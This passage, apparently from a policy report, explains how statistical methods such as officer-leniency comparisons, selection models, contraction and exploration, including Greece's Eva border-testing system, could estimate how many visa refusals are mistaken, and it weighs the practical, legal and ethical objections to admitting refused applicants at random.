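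The assumption is more plausible in lending, where many decisions come from recorded data. Coston and colleagues used it to study fairness. Many models predict about equally well overall but treat groups differently. Their algorithm picks the model with the smallest gap between groups from all those of a given type whose average error is within a chosen margin of an existing model's. On credit records with missing outcomes, it produced a model with a smaller gap than the existing one, and extrapolation could achieve smaller gaps than reweighting. They also examined COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Its scores differed more between Black and white defendants than those of any comparably accurate model in their set. A visa authority could use the same search to check whether a tool that doesn't use nationality would predict about as well, but the answer for refused applicants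 would again depend on what officers had left out of the file.

### Modelling what officers saw

Selection models, which James Heckman developed to study wages, allow for hidden information by using two equations. The first predicts approval from the recorded features and an unrecorded factor, such as the impression an applicant made at interview. The second predicts conduct from the recorded features and another unrecorded factor. The model estimates the correlation between the two unrecorded factors. If they are correlated, officers knew something relevant that is not in the file.

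The usual version assumes that both factors follow a bell curve. If an applicant's file gave her a 50% chance of approval and she was approved, her expected impression score is 0.8 standard deviations above average. For an approved applicant with a 90% chance, it is only 0.2 above, because officers would have approved nearly everyone with that file. A refused applicant with a 90% chance has an expected score about 1.75 standard deviations below average, since something must have counted heavily against her. In Heckman's original method, the researcher calculates the expected score for each approved person and adds it to the equation for the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a breach, researchers usually fit both equations together.

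The method is convincing only if it uses a variable that affects the decision but has no other connection with the applicant's conduct. The strictness of the officer who happened to get the file might qualify, as might the length of that day's queue. Savings and nationality don't, because either could be related to both the decision and the conduct. Without such a variable, the estimate depends on the exact shape of the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check for people who never travelled. Researchers who have one can often compare officers directly instead of assuming a curve.

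### Cases that every officer refuses

The methods above have little data to work with when officers refuse nearly everyone with a certain kind of file. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the officers' own judgement in these cases. They first fit a model that predicts the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the predicted chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they assume that the experts were right and record the outcome the experts expected. They can then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

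The researchers tested this on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, using 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. Each referral had more than 800 variables, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days. On the real records, the method made no difference to the models' overall ability to rank cases by risk, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. It helped greatly when the researchers altered the data so that all such dismissals were correct. Because that test assumed the staff were right, it gives no evidence about whether they are.

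Agreement is also hard to measure when only one person decides each case. A model may confidently predict a refusal just because one harsh officer handled all the similar applications. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more. If the prediction depends heavily on one or two people, they do not treat it as agreement. In the child-welfare data, this made the model more precise for a group of high-risk cases that call workers recognised but removals from home did not fully capture. The researchers warn that experts may also agree because of a shared bias, which the data alone cannot rule out.

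That warning applies strongly to visas. Officers follow the same guidance and may see the same risk profiles, so refusals by thirty officers are not thirty independent opinions. In the earlier example, where all 150 applicants from country Q were refused, the method would count the refusals as evidence of risk, record 150 breaches and put the overall breach rate at 19.25%, the highest figure compatible with the records.

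### Comparing strict and lenient officers

A better approach to hidden information uses disagreement between officers. Suppose a visa office randomly assigns 1,000 similar applications to each of two pools of officers. Both pools then receive about the same mix of applicants, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

| | Lenient pool | Strict pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
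| Approved | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Approved and breached | 63 | 28 | 35 |
| Approved and complied | 837 | 672 | 165 |

If the lenient pool would have approved everyone the strict pool approved, the pools differ by 200 applicants whom only the lenient pool would let in. Of these, 35 breached and 165 complied, so 82.5% of the strict pool's extra refusals were mistaken. A statistician can calculate this without knowing what the officers saw.

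With only 1,000 applications in each pool, the 95% confidence interval for the 82.5% estimate runs from about 73% to 92%. With 100,000 in each, the margin would be about one percentage point either way. A country that decides millions of applications a year has enough cases for a precise estimate, if it can meet the method's other conditions.

The 82.5% figure applies only to the 200 applicants on whom the pools differ. The lenient pool would also have refused the other 100 applicants whom the strict pool refused, and the comparison provides no evidence about their conduct. They are probably riskier, so it would be wrong to apply the figure to all 300 refusals.

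The comparison also depends on the lenient pool approving everyone the strict pool would approve, a condition economists call monotonicity. It can fail if the pools differ in skill or in what worries them, as well as in strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. The judge who finds the most people liable holds 590 liable, of whom 570 are negligent and 20 are careful. The judge who finds the fewest holds 510 liable, of whom 330 are negligent and 180 are careful. If we treated the first judge as merely stricter, we would conclude that the extra 80 findings of liability included 240 negligent people, which is impossible.

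Smaller violations give answers that look reasonable. Suppose the strict visa pool would approve 50 people whom the lenient pool would refuse, perhaps because its officers care less about bank balances. The lenient pool would then approve 250 people whom the strict pool would refuse. Between 35 and 63 of those 250 would breach, a rate of 14% to about 25%, and the calculated 17.5% might not describe any actual group of applicants.

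Economists call random assignment of officers an instrument, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) work out when an instrument reveals the breach rate of all applicants, not just those about whom officers differ. Their formula for two pools is the same ratio, 35 divided by 200, and it gives the rate for all applicants if the officer's effect on a person's chance of approval is unrelated to that person's risk of a breach.

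That condition must be false in this example. In the lenient pool of 1,000 applicants, 63 people breached and only 100 were refused. Even if all 100 would have breached, the total would be 163, or 16.3%, so a rate of 17.5% for everyone is too high. The condition probably fails because the extra people whom lenient officers approve are doubtful cases, not a cross-section of applicants. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many practical uses.

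### Testing a model by contraction

Contraction uses the same difference between officers to test a screening model. The researcher uses a model fitted to other cases to rank the lenient pool's 900 approved applicants, whose outcomes are known, by risk. The researcher then treats the 200 riskiest as refused, which leaves 700 approvals, as in the strict pool, and compares the number of breaches among these 700 with the strict pool's 28.

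If the model's 200 new refusals include 43 of the 63 breaches, 20 remain, and the model has done better than the strict officers, who had 28. If they include only 30, 33 remain, and it has done worse. Refusing 200 people at random would leave about 49. The test can also hold breaches constant. If the model needs to refuse only 120 of the 900 to get down to 28 breaches, it approves 780 people where the strict officers approved 700, with 80 fewer refusals for the same number of breaches.

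This comparison uses only observed outcomes and does not require the strict pool's approvals to be nested within the lenient pool's. But it tests a model working with lenient officers, who have already refused 100 people, some of whom the model might have approved on its own. Contraction therefore cannot show that the model could replace the officers. It also cannot test a policy that approves more than 90% of applicants, or one that admits the kinds of people whom even lenient officers refuse, among whom self-confirming refusals would be hardest to find.

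### Evidence from bail courts

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, which examined bail decisions in New York City. Judges there see whichever defendants come up during their shifts, so strict and lenient judges handle similar cases. The study estimated that a model could reduce crime (defined mainly as failure to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

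Those headline figures come from a simulation in which the model could release defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate some outcomes from those of similar released defendants. Contraction avoids that step, and its results also favoured the model, but it covers a narrower range of policies. The estimates are good evidence that judges made many avoidable errors, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a court adopted the model, since judges might not follow it.

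Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used New York's judges to ask whether Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct had the same chance of release. This is a test of equality of opportunity. In visa terms, the quantity needed for each group is

approval rate among compliers = approved people who complied / all people who would have complied

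With good exit records, officials can count the top line. For the bottom line they need the group's average breach rate, including those refused.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries. Officers approve 900 from the first, of whom 855 comply, and 700 from the second, of whom 651 comply. If 8% of all applicants from the first country and 12% from the second would breach their visa terms if admitted, then 920 and 880 would comply. Officers approved 93% and 74% of these potential compliers, so risk explains little of the 20-point gap in approvals. But if the second country's breach rate is 30%, it has 700 potential compliers. Officers approved 93% of them, so potential compliers from both countries had the same chance of approval.

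Arnold and colleagues estimated average risk by race from differences between judges. They extended the pattern among real judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone. In the two-pool example, breaches rise from 28 to 63 as approvals rise from 700 to 900, and a straight line reaches about 80 at 1,000 approvals. But the breach rate was 4% in the strict pool and 17.5% among the extra 200 approvals, so the last 100 applicants could well be riskier still. If 40% of them would breach, the total is 103. The estimate improves with many decision-makers, some of whom approve almost everyone.

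Arnold and colleagues found that two-thirds of the gap in New York release rates between white and Black defendants came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. Using a further model, they found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. Their analysis shows much more than a comparison of raw release rates would, and a visa authority could in principle apply it to nationalities.

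More recent work tries to make these methods more reliable. D'Amour reports that Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues have given several common shortcuts for evaluating models a firmer statistical basis and applied their methods to criminal justice. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers who differed in strictness and based their decisions partly on a factor withheld from the models. They then hid the outcomes of the loans the simulated officers rejected.

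Their method predicted repayment better than a model fitted only to the approved loans, and its advantage grew as the concealed factor became more important. Reweighting by recorded features hardly helped. Using a range for each applicant's risk worked better than using an exact figure, even when the assumption behind the exact figure was true. Chen and colleagues think this is because the exact version divides one estimate by another, which makes it unstable. But the simulated officers received their cases at random, so the test does not show how well the method would work under ordinary office practice.

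### No published estimate for visas

No published study appears to have used any of these methods to estimate how many visa refusals were mistaken. The closest immigration study is about detention. According to Chen and colleagues, Dimitris Bertsimas and Mohammad Fazel-Zarandi (2022) compared strict and lenient detention using the near-random assignment of people to prisons with different release rates.

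Other research uses similar techniques or data to answer different questions. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) estimates whether refugees whom a country has already agreed to take would have found work if an algorithm had sent them to a different place. It uses simulated refugees, in groups of 100 with ten possible destinations, so that their employment in every destination is known.

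*An Exploration of H-1B Visa Applications in the United States* (2018) trained models to predict whether the Department of Labor would certify an employer's application for a skilled worker. The models' labels, like those of Canada's triage model, are official decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Canada's visa triage, shows how applicants try to work out why officers refused them, but does not measure how often refusals are mistaken.

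Access to data is probably a large part of the reason. A researcher would need complete files on refused applicants, the identity of the officer who decided each case, and records that reliably link applicants to their later travel. New York court records supply the equivalent for bail, but visa departments release little of this data. The departments' own analysts could attempt the work, but they would face several problems that bail researchers largely avoid.

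### Why officers' caseloads are not comparable

Triage deliberately gives harder cases to particular officers, as CARS does in Britain, so a higher refusal rate doesn't show that an officer is stricter. Suppose the junior officers approve 950 of 1,000 applications, with 38 breaches, and the senior officers approve 650 of 1,000, with 26. If we treated these as lenient and strict pools, we would find 12 breaches among the extra 300 approvals and conclude that 96% of them were safe. But because the senior officers had different applicants, their extra refusals might have been entirely justified.

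Analysts could instead compare officers of the same grade who take complex cases from one queue. They would have to check that chance determines who gets which file, since some officers may specialise in certain countries or pass difficult applications to colleagues. If applicants' age, savings or nationality differ noticeably between officers, the comparison is unreliable. Similar averages make it more credible, but the caseloads could still differ in ways the records don't show.

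The officer must also affect applicants' recorded conduct only through the decision. A strict officer may ask for more documents and take longer, so some applicants get their visas too late to travel. People who never travel cannot overstay, so the strict officer's approvals would look safer for a reason unrelated to selection. Refused applicants can also reapply and get a different officer. If analysts treat the second application as a new case, the lenient officers' pool may include people whom strict officers have already refused, so the comparison should start from first applications.

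Poor conduct data would distort even a perfect experiment. The direction depends on the kind of error:

| What the records do | Recorded breaches, lenient and strict | Apparent share of the extra 200 who complied |
|---|---|---|
| Record every breach correctly | 63 and 28 | 82.5% |
| Also flag 4% of compliant visitors as overstayers | about 96 and 55 | about 79% |
| Catch only one breach in three | 21 and about 9 | about 94% |

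False alarms make refusals look slightly more justified, while undetected breaches make them look much less justified. Undetected breaches are a real concern. *Visa Overstays*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that campaigns for less immigration, reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, warned in 2004 that official figures might significantly understate overstaying, because they covered only people still in the country illegally and left out overstayers who had since gained legal status. In Britain, using asylum claims as the outcome would reduce the measurement problem, but an asylum claim is not a breach.

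### Claims that need fewer assumptions

Some useful conclusions hold even when the approvals are not nested, meaning that the lenient pool would have refused some people the strict pool approved. In the two-pool example, the lenient pool approved 837 people who went on to comply, so at least 837 of every 1,000 applicants would comply if approved. The strict pool received a similar 1,000 applicants but approved only 672 who complied. Apart from sampling error, it must therefore have refused at least 165 people who would have complied, or 55% of its 300 refusals.

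The strict pool could have refused at most 265 people by mistake, if all 100 people whom the lenient pool refused would also have complied. So between 55% and 88% of the strict pool's refusals were mistaken. Without the lenient pool for comparison, the worst-case range would have been 0% to 100%. The 55% minimum depends on the conduct data. If the records caught only half of the breaches in each pool, the true counts would be 126 and 56, and the minimum would fall from 165 mistaken refusals to 130.

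Chen and colleagues prove that the tightest possible range for the breach rate of all applicants runs from the highest lower bound given by any pool to the lowest upper bound. Here that range is 6.3% to 16.3%, and both limits come from the lenient pool, so the strict pool doesn't narrow it. Two pools can give a narrower range together than either gives alone if they are lenient towards different people. Suppose half of all applicants come from country P and half from country Q. One pool approves 95% of those from P and 60% of those from Q, and the other does the reverse. Each pool refuses 22.5% of applicants, so its records alone leave a range 22.5 percentage points wide. Using the first pool's records for P and the second's for Q narrows the range to 5 points or less.

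If officials assume that no kind of applicant has more than a 50% chance of breaching, even given everything the officer knew, the range narrows further, with its upper end falling from 16.3% to 11.3%. People outside the visa office can understand this assumption and argue about it.

An analyst who cannot compare officers can still calculate how much hidden information they would have needed to justify the refusals. In the savings example, 10% of approved applicants with low savings breached, which is odds of 1 to 9. For half of the 200 refusals to be correct, the refused applicants' odds of a breach would have to be nine times as high as those of approved applicants with the same file. An officer might learn that much from an interview or a call to an employer, but probably not from six minutes with the same documents. The calculation does not establish how many refusals were mistaken, but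 officials who defend the refusals would need to explain what their officers knew that was so informative.

Finally, officials can use existing records to decide which missing outcomes are most worth obtaining. *Hidden Tails* calculates how much each further outcome would reduce uncertainty about a model's worst losses, and ranks the outcomes by their value relative to cost. In the two-pool example, the whole gap between 6.3% and 16.3% comes from the 100 people refused in the lenient pool. If officials learned how even a random sample of such applicants would behave, they could estimate where in that range the true rate lies.

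## Obtaining outcomes for people who would have been refused

Past records leave a range of possibilities for how refused applicants would have behaved if admitted. A government can narrow the range by admitting some people it would otherwise refuse and recording whether they comply. This is exploration, which means approving or checking cases that the current rule would not select, in order to learn from them. Border agencies already explore with medical tests and searches, but admitting people for this purpose is far more contentious.

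### What a rule can learn from the cases it accepts

Computer scientists call the underlying problem apple tasting. Someone sorting apples can find out whether one is rotten only by biting into it. Biting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the sorter discovers only the first. In visa screening, approving an applicant corresponds to biting the apple. David Helmbold and colleagues analysed the problem in 2000, and *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filters and decisions about releasing offenders as examples.

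Suppose applicants fall into thousands of types, everyone of the same type behaves alike, and only one type would comply. A tool that refused everybody would never discover that type. If it approved 1% of unfamiliar applicants at random, it would make about 100 mistaken approvals among 10,000 applicants. It would also refuse about 100 applicants of the compliant type, on average, before it approved one and could recognise the rest. The total of about 200 mistakes matches the limit from Helmbold's formula for this case, twice the square root of the number of applicants. Now suppose that only one type would breach. A tool that approved every unfamiliar applicant would make a single mistake, because the first breach would identify the type. Learning therefore takes far fewer mistakes here when the tool starts with approvals than when it starts with refusals.

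Raman and colleagues proved that exploration still works when applicants of the same type behave differently, as real applicants do. If the possible rules are not too complex, the number of mistakes beyond those the best rule in hindsight would make grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many applicants would bring only about ten times as many extra mistakes. Raman and colleagues count mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals as equally bad, which few governments do.

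Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose which case to decide next, as a company does when it picks candidates to interview. This greatly reduces mistakes for some problems. But in the example with one compliant type among an unlimited number, mistakes still grow at about the square-root rate, so choosing the order of cases does not remove the need to approve some doubtful ones.

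Whether exploration should ever stop depends on how much weight later results get. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) considers a group whose members all look the same and takes into account losses from decisions made while learning. If later results count for less than earlier ones, the best policy accepts people until the evidence is bad enough, then stops permanently. If all periods count equally, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance.

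### Why a fixed threshold can stay wrong

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, showed how this applies to tools that score people and accept everyone above a threshold. They simulated a new bank that knew applicants' credit scores, from 300 to 820, but not how repayment varied with the score. It would profit from lending to people with at least a 70% chance of repaying. The bank first lent only to people above a cautious threshold, then fitted a model to their repayments and used it to decide whom to lend to. When the initial threshold was 650 or higher, the bank's later decisions were practically useless, however much data it collected. More lenient initial thresholds led to nearly optimal decisions.

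They also proved that a sequence of such rules can fail permanently. Many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the available data. If a rule is too strict but right about everyone it accepts, it produces no errors to learn from, and the next version will not accept anyone the last one refused. The proof does not cover every method, since a model can also lower its threshold by extrapolating from accepted cases, but its predictions about people below the old threshold are then untested.

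The remedy is to give everyone some chance of acceptance. If a lender accepts 2% of the people below its threshold at random, each person accepted this way represents 50 people below the threshold in the lender's estimates. The lender can still accept everyone above the threshold, so it doesn't have to refuse anyone who seems safe. If the chance of acceptance is very small, the estimates become unstable.

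Exploration does not have to be random. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that accepting every nth case would also work, and *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) studies learners that make no random choices. According to Devale and colleagues, avoiding randomness worsens performance by a factor that grows only very slowly with the number of cases. In practice, though, anyone who knows the method can predict its decisions. For example, a smuggler who knows that officers search every fiftieth car can count the cars ahead to avoid being searched.

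### Greece's Eva system

The best-documented border system that deliberately explored was Eva, which Greece used in 2020 to decide which travellers to test for COVID-19. It updated itself from test results, unlike the rule-based tools that sort British and Dutch visa applications. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that Greece had planned to test arrivals at random, because this required no system for collecting and processing travellers' data. Eva instead chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August until the end of October. Each day in August and September, it processed forms from about 41,830 households and allocated about 5,400 tests, enough for about one arriving household in six.

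Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving their origin, age group and gender. Eva grouped them into types, usually by country and sometimes by region, and revised the types each week. Every day it used roughly the past two weeks of test results to estimate the infection rate for each type. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected and few came from some countries, so Eva pulled estimates based on little data towards the overall average. For example, one positive in 100 tests suggests a rate of 1%. If Eva gives the average of 0.2% as much weight as 500 earlier tests, the estimate becomes 2 positives in 600, or 0.33%.

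Eva then gave each type a score that combined its estimated infection rate with the uncertainty of that estimate. A type with a moderate rate and few recent tests could receive tests ahead of one with a slightly higher but well-established rate. Results came back within two days and fed into the next estimates. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if Eva had tested only the types with the highest current estimates, it would have had no recent data on many others within days and could have missed a sudden outbreak among them. They had to justify the exploratory tests to officials, who could see them as wasteful. It helped to show how uncertain the estimates were for rarely tested types.

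To compare Eva with random testing, the researchers reweighted Eva's results. Suppose Eva tested 40% of one type of traveler and 10% of another, while random testing would have tested 17% of each. Each infection Eva found in the first type then counts as 0.425 infections under random testing (0.17/0.40), and each one in the second counts as 1.7 (0.17/0.10). The method works only if every type had some chance of being tested, so Eva's exploration also made this evaluation possible.

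| | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Share of travellers tested | 18% | 31% |
| Infections random testing would have found, as a share of Eva's | 54% | 73% |
| Eva's advantage over random testing | 1.85 times | 1.36 times |

Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, which left less to gain from targeting. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as it would have by targeting countries based on their published cases, deaths or test results. These comparisons show that learning from recent tests helped, but not how much of the gain came from exploration.

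National statistics were a poor guide to infection among travellers. Models that used published case, death and testing figures to identify countries where more than 0.5% of symptomless travellers were infected had an AUROC of 0.504 to 0.523, barely better than chance. Visa officials could make a similar mistake if they use national statistics to infer how a country's tourists will behave.

*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of systems that learn by acting, found that few studies had solved large problems in practice and named Eva, the Greek deployment, as an exception. But Greece had no test results for foreigners from countries on an EU blacklist, because it barred them from entering. It tested every Greek citizen arriving from those countries, but returning Greeks may have had a different infection rate from the barred foreigners.

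### Random checks of goods and travellers

Customs officers face a similar choice when they decide which goods to inspect. *GraphFC* (2023) describes the usual practice, in which customs administrations rank declarations by the expected fraud and penalty and inspect those at the top. Officers don't find out whether the declarations they leave alone were fraudulent, so if smugglers change their methods, the ranking may not reflect this.

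*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated the same choice for insurers. An insurer that always investigated the claims its model rated most suspicious could fail to learn the correct model, even after many investigations. When it chose claims at random in proportion to their estimated chance of fraud, it appeared to learn correctly. Under that rule, a claim rated at 20% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 2%, but either can be chosen. The evidence comes from simulations, and the general conditions under which the rule works are still a conjecture.

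They also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible fraud rate for each group and investigates the group with the highest draw. It learned inefficiently about groups where fraud is rare. This matters at borders, where most groups have low rates of what officers are looking for.

Customs agencies combine random checks with risk-based targeting. The European Union's customs code calls for controls "other than random checks" to rest mainly on risk analysis, so officers are expected to do both. Sundong Kim and colleagues simulated inspections on several years of import records from three countries. They found that inspecting some uncertain declarations as well as the most suspicious ones eventually caught more fraud than inspecting only the most suspicious, because trade patterns changed.

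U.S. Customs and Border Protection has measured what its officers miss through a programme called COMPEX, in which officers fully examine a random sample of the people and vehicles they would otherwise have let through. Suppose a million travellers arrive, and officers search the 20,000 who look most suspicious and find 1,000 violations. They also search 2,000 of the others at random and find four violations. That implies about 1,960 missed violations among the remaining 980,000 travellers, so targeted searches catch about a third of the total. Because the random sample contains only four violations, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 65%, but the agency could not estimate it without that sample.

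Randomly checking people is very different from randomly admitting them. A search or swab reveals something that is already true, such as a hidden package or an infection, and usually takes minutes. It cannot reveal whether a visa applicant will later decide to stay. Random searches show what officers overlook among people they admit, and can show that officers are searching the wrong groups, but they provide no evidence about how people refused visas or turned away at the border would have behaved.

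### How many people a government would need to admit

The number of admissions needed is surprisingly small. To estimate a breach rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

This gives 384 people for a breach rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, and about 38 of them would breach. British officers refused 553,632 visit visas in the year to June 2025, so the sample would be about one in every 1,442 refusals.

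If refused applicants are riskier than this, the sample must be larger for the same precision. A breach rate near 30% requires 896 people, and one near 50% requires 1,067. But even a less precise estimate would be far better than none. In the earlier example, officers approved 800 of 1,000 applicants, 40 of whom breached, and refused the other 200. With no outcomes for the refused, the overall breach rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. If a random sample of 384 people from a large pool of similar refusals had a breach rate of 30%, the margin of error would be 4.6 points. The overall rate would then be between about 9% and 11%, and between 65% and 75% of the refusals would have been mistaken.

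Officers should first decide every case as usual. A computer should then pick some of the refusals at random and issue visas instead, because officers choosing which refusals to reverse would pick the safest. The sample will then include people whom officers refused because of an odd answer at interview or a hunch they never wrote down, in the same proportions as refusals generally. This avoids the problem of unrecorded information, which limits most estimates from past records.

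Each group that officials want to assess needs its own sample, because an average breach rate of 10% might combine a rate of 5% in one group with 40% in another. Britain has more than 200 risk profiles for visit visas. Sampling 384 refusals for each of 200 profiles would mean admitting 76,800 people, or about 14% of the year's refusals. For a group with only 1,000 refusals, the formula can be adjusted for the small total, but the government would still have to admit 278 people. Officials could reduce these numbers by pulling small groups' estimates towards the average, as Eva did, but they would have to assume that the groups resemble one another.

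The government must also be able to tell who went home. In Britain's last published exit-check data, 4.4% of people had no recorded departure. If the same share of a sample went home unrecorded, a true breach rate of 10% would look like 14.4%, and a bigger sample would not correct the error. But officials can contact a few hundred people individually, which they could not do for two million visitors. They would need to wait until the visas expired, since people who know they are being watched may be more likely to leave.

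### Visa lotteries and lifted visa requirements

Some governments allocate visas by chance. The United States offers up to 55,000 permanent visas a year through its diversity lottery, and New Zealand has used ballots to choose migrants from Tonga and other Pacific countries. These lotteries show little about mistaken refusals. Winners must still meet the requirements and pass the usual checks, so officials can still refuse the people whose conduct is unknown. Permanent migrants also have no duty to leave, so the lotteries provide no data on overstaying.

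Lotteries are more useful for showing how other methods can go wrong. David McKenzie, Steven Stillman and John Gibson estimated the income gain from migration by comparing Tongans who had won New Zealand's ballot and moved with those who had entered and lost. They then repeated the estimate using people who had never entered as the comparison group. Most of the standard statistical methods now overestimated the gain, by 20% to 82%, because people who wanted to migrate differed from others in ways that the data did not fully record. Refused visa applicants may also differ from approved ones in ways that the data do not fully record.

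Lifting a visa requirement comes closer to the missing experiment, because people whom officers would have refused can then travel. Suppose officers used to approve 900 of 1,000 applicants from a country, and 27 of the 900 breached. The government then drops the requirement, 1,500 people come and 75 breach. If the original 900 behave as before, 48 of the other 600 breach. Those 600 are the 100 people officers would have refused and 500 who would never have applied. Even if all 48 were among the 100, at least 52 of those refusals would have been mistaken.

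Canada stopped requiring visas from Mexicans in December 2016 and brought back a partial requirement in February 2024. Asylum claims by Mexicans rose from a few hundred in 2016 to about 24,000 in 2023. The rise is good evidence that a visa requirement can hold down asylum claims, but not that officers had been refusing the right people. Many of the claimants might never have applied for a visa, conditions in Mexico changed over those years, and an asylum claim is not in itself a breach. A change that applies to a whole country at once also leaves no comparable group of travellers who still need visas.

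### Refusals overturned on review

People who successfully challenge a refusal also provide some of the missing outcomes. Administrative reviews overturned 4,229 British refusals in 18 months, including 391 for short English courses. Tuckett reports that managers claimed a "very high percentage" of those students later sought asylum.

If the managers are right, this should worry anyone who assumes that most refusals are mistaken. But these students are unusual in several ways.

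People who win a review may differ from other refused applicants, because reviewers look for caseworking errors and do not predict whether the applicant will go home. Until April 2025, the rules for short English courses had no test of whether an applicant was a genuine student. Officers found it hard to refuse people they suspected of abusing the route if the application contained no false information. A reviewer could therefore overturn a refusal because the rules did not support it, even if the officer's suspicion was correct. On such a route, the people who win reviews may include an unusually large share whom officers were right to suspect.

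The people who ask for a review are also a selected group. Tuckett (2026) explains in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* that only certain kinds of refusal qualify. Applicants abroad have 28 days to apply and usually pay £80. The government originally promised a result within 28 days but now warns that it can take 12 months or more. Someone who wanted to study English this year may well give up and enrol in another country, while someone who needs to reach Britain has more reason to persist.

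Suppose officers refuse 1,000 students, half of whom would claim asylum if admitted and half of whom would study and go home. If 10% of the first group win a review but only 2% of the second group do, 60 students will receive visas and 50 of them will claim asylum. The asylum rate among students whose refusals were overturned is then 83%, although only 50% of all the refused students would have claimed. On another visa route, overturned refusals could instead understate the rate, if applicants with steady jobs and good lawyers are more likely to win.

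The 391 cases are also a small share of refusals on their own route. Officers refused 9,593 applications for short English courses in the year to June 2025 alone, three times as many as the year before. Only certain visit visa refusals qualify for review, so these cases reveal very little about the 553,632 refused visitors.

Refusals that managers reverse before the applicant hears the result could be better evidence if the Home Office tracked what happened to all of those applicants. In the inspectors' sample of 100 visa holders with removal notices for overstaying, two had received visas because a manager overturned an officer's refusal. These two cases are little evidence that the officers judged better than the managers, because the inspectors selected only people who had overstayed. The same managers may have overturned refusals for hundreds of others who went home on time.

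### Objections to random admission

Security is the most serious objection. Officials would issue visas to people their own officers expected to breach the terms, and someone could be hurt. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that deploying a policy to learn from it may be infeasible where the consequences are grave, and Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip.

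A visa authority could exclude anyone with a serious criminal record, a security warning or a forged document, and sample only from people refused because an officer doubted that they would go home. If it admitted 384 such people and 30% breached their visa conditions, there would be about 115 breaches. For comparison, the Home Office served removal notices for overstaying on 19,235 visa holders in the year to February 2025. The breaches would still do harm, because removing an overstayer is slow and expensive, but about 269 people would make visits that they would otherwise have been wrongly denied.

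The exclusions are also necessary for a statistical reason. If none of 384 people commits a serious attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, which no government would accept. Random admission can measure common breaches such as overstaying, but it cannot show that people flagged as dangerous are safe.

Officials could reduce the risk further by admitting only borderline applicants, whom officers nearly approved. This is probably the easiest version to defend, because officers are unsure about these applicants, but the results would apply only to borderline refusals. If the borderline group does well, the government could relax the rule and then sample a slightly riskier group. It might still never reach a nationality that officers refuse almost automatically, where a long-held mistake would be hardest to find. A refundable deposit would also lower the risk, but the government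 would then learn how people behave with money at stake.

Another objection is that random admission treats equals unequally. Two people with the same weak bank statement apply, and one gets a visa by luck. But the experiment refuses nobody who would otherwise have been approved, and visit visas have no quota, so one person's luck does not take a place from another. The objection is stronger on capped routes, such as Britain's 45,000 seasonal worker places for 2025. Luck already affects applicants to some extent, because some officers are stricter than others. An open draw gives everyone in it an equal chance, unless officials sample smaller nationality groups more heavily to get precise estimates. In that case, people from larger groups have a worse chance because of their passports.

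The law is a bigger obstacle. British rules require visitors to satisfy an officer that they will leave, European rules require refusal if there is reasonable doubt that they will, and American law presumes that most visitors intend to stay and requires them to prove otherwise. An officer who approves someone without being satisfied that they will leave is not applying those rules. British ministers can grant permission outside the immigration rules, but a standing programme would be much safer legally with explicit authority from parliament. Sampling nationalities at different rates would also need its own justification under British equality law.

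Applicants might also try to exploit the draw. If it selected one refusal in 1,442, someone relying on it would need 1,442 applications on average, which at £127 each would cost about £183,000. If officials sampled 278 of a group's 1,000 refusals, the average cost would be only about £457, and visa agents would soon notice. Counting only first applications and keeping the sampled groups secret until afterwards would help. If applicants found out anyway, new kinds of people would apply, and the results would no longer describe the people officers used to refuse.

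Governments that will not admit applicants at random can still choose at random which decisions to check more closely. Officials could pick 384 planned refusals at random and interview each applicant, or call the applicant's bank and employer, before sending the letters. They could do the same for some approvals to test their risk profiles. Hundreds of extra checks would add little to the work of a department where 36,263 document checks on visit applications went unanswered in 18 months. The trial would reveal refusals based on factual errors that a phone call could have corrected, but not whether the remaining applicants, whose papers were genuine but unpersuasive, would have gone home.

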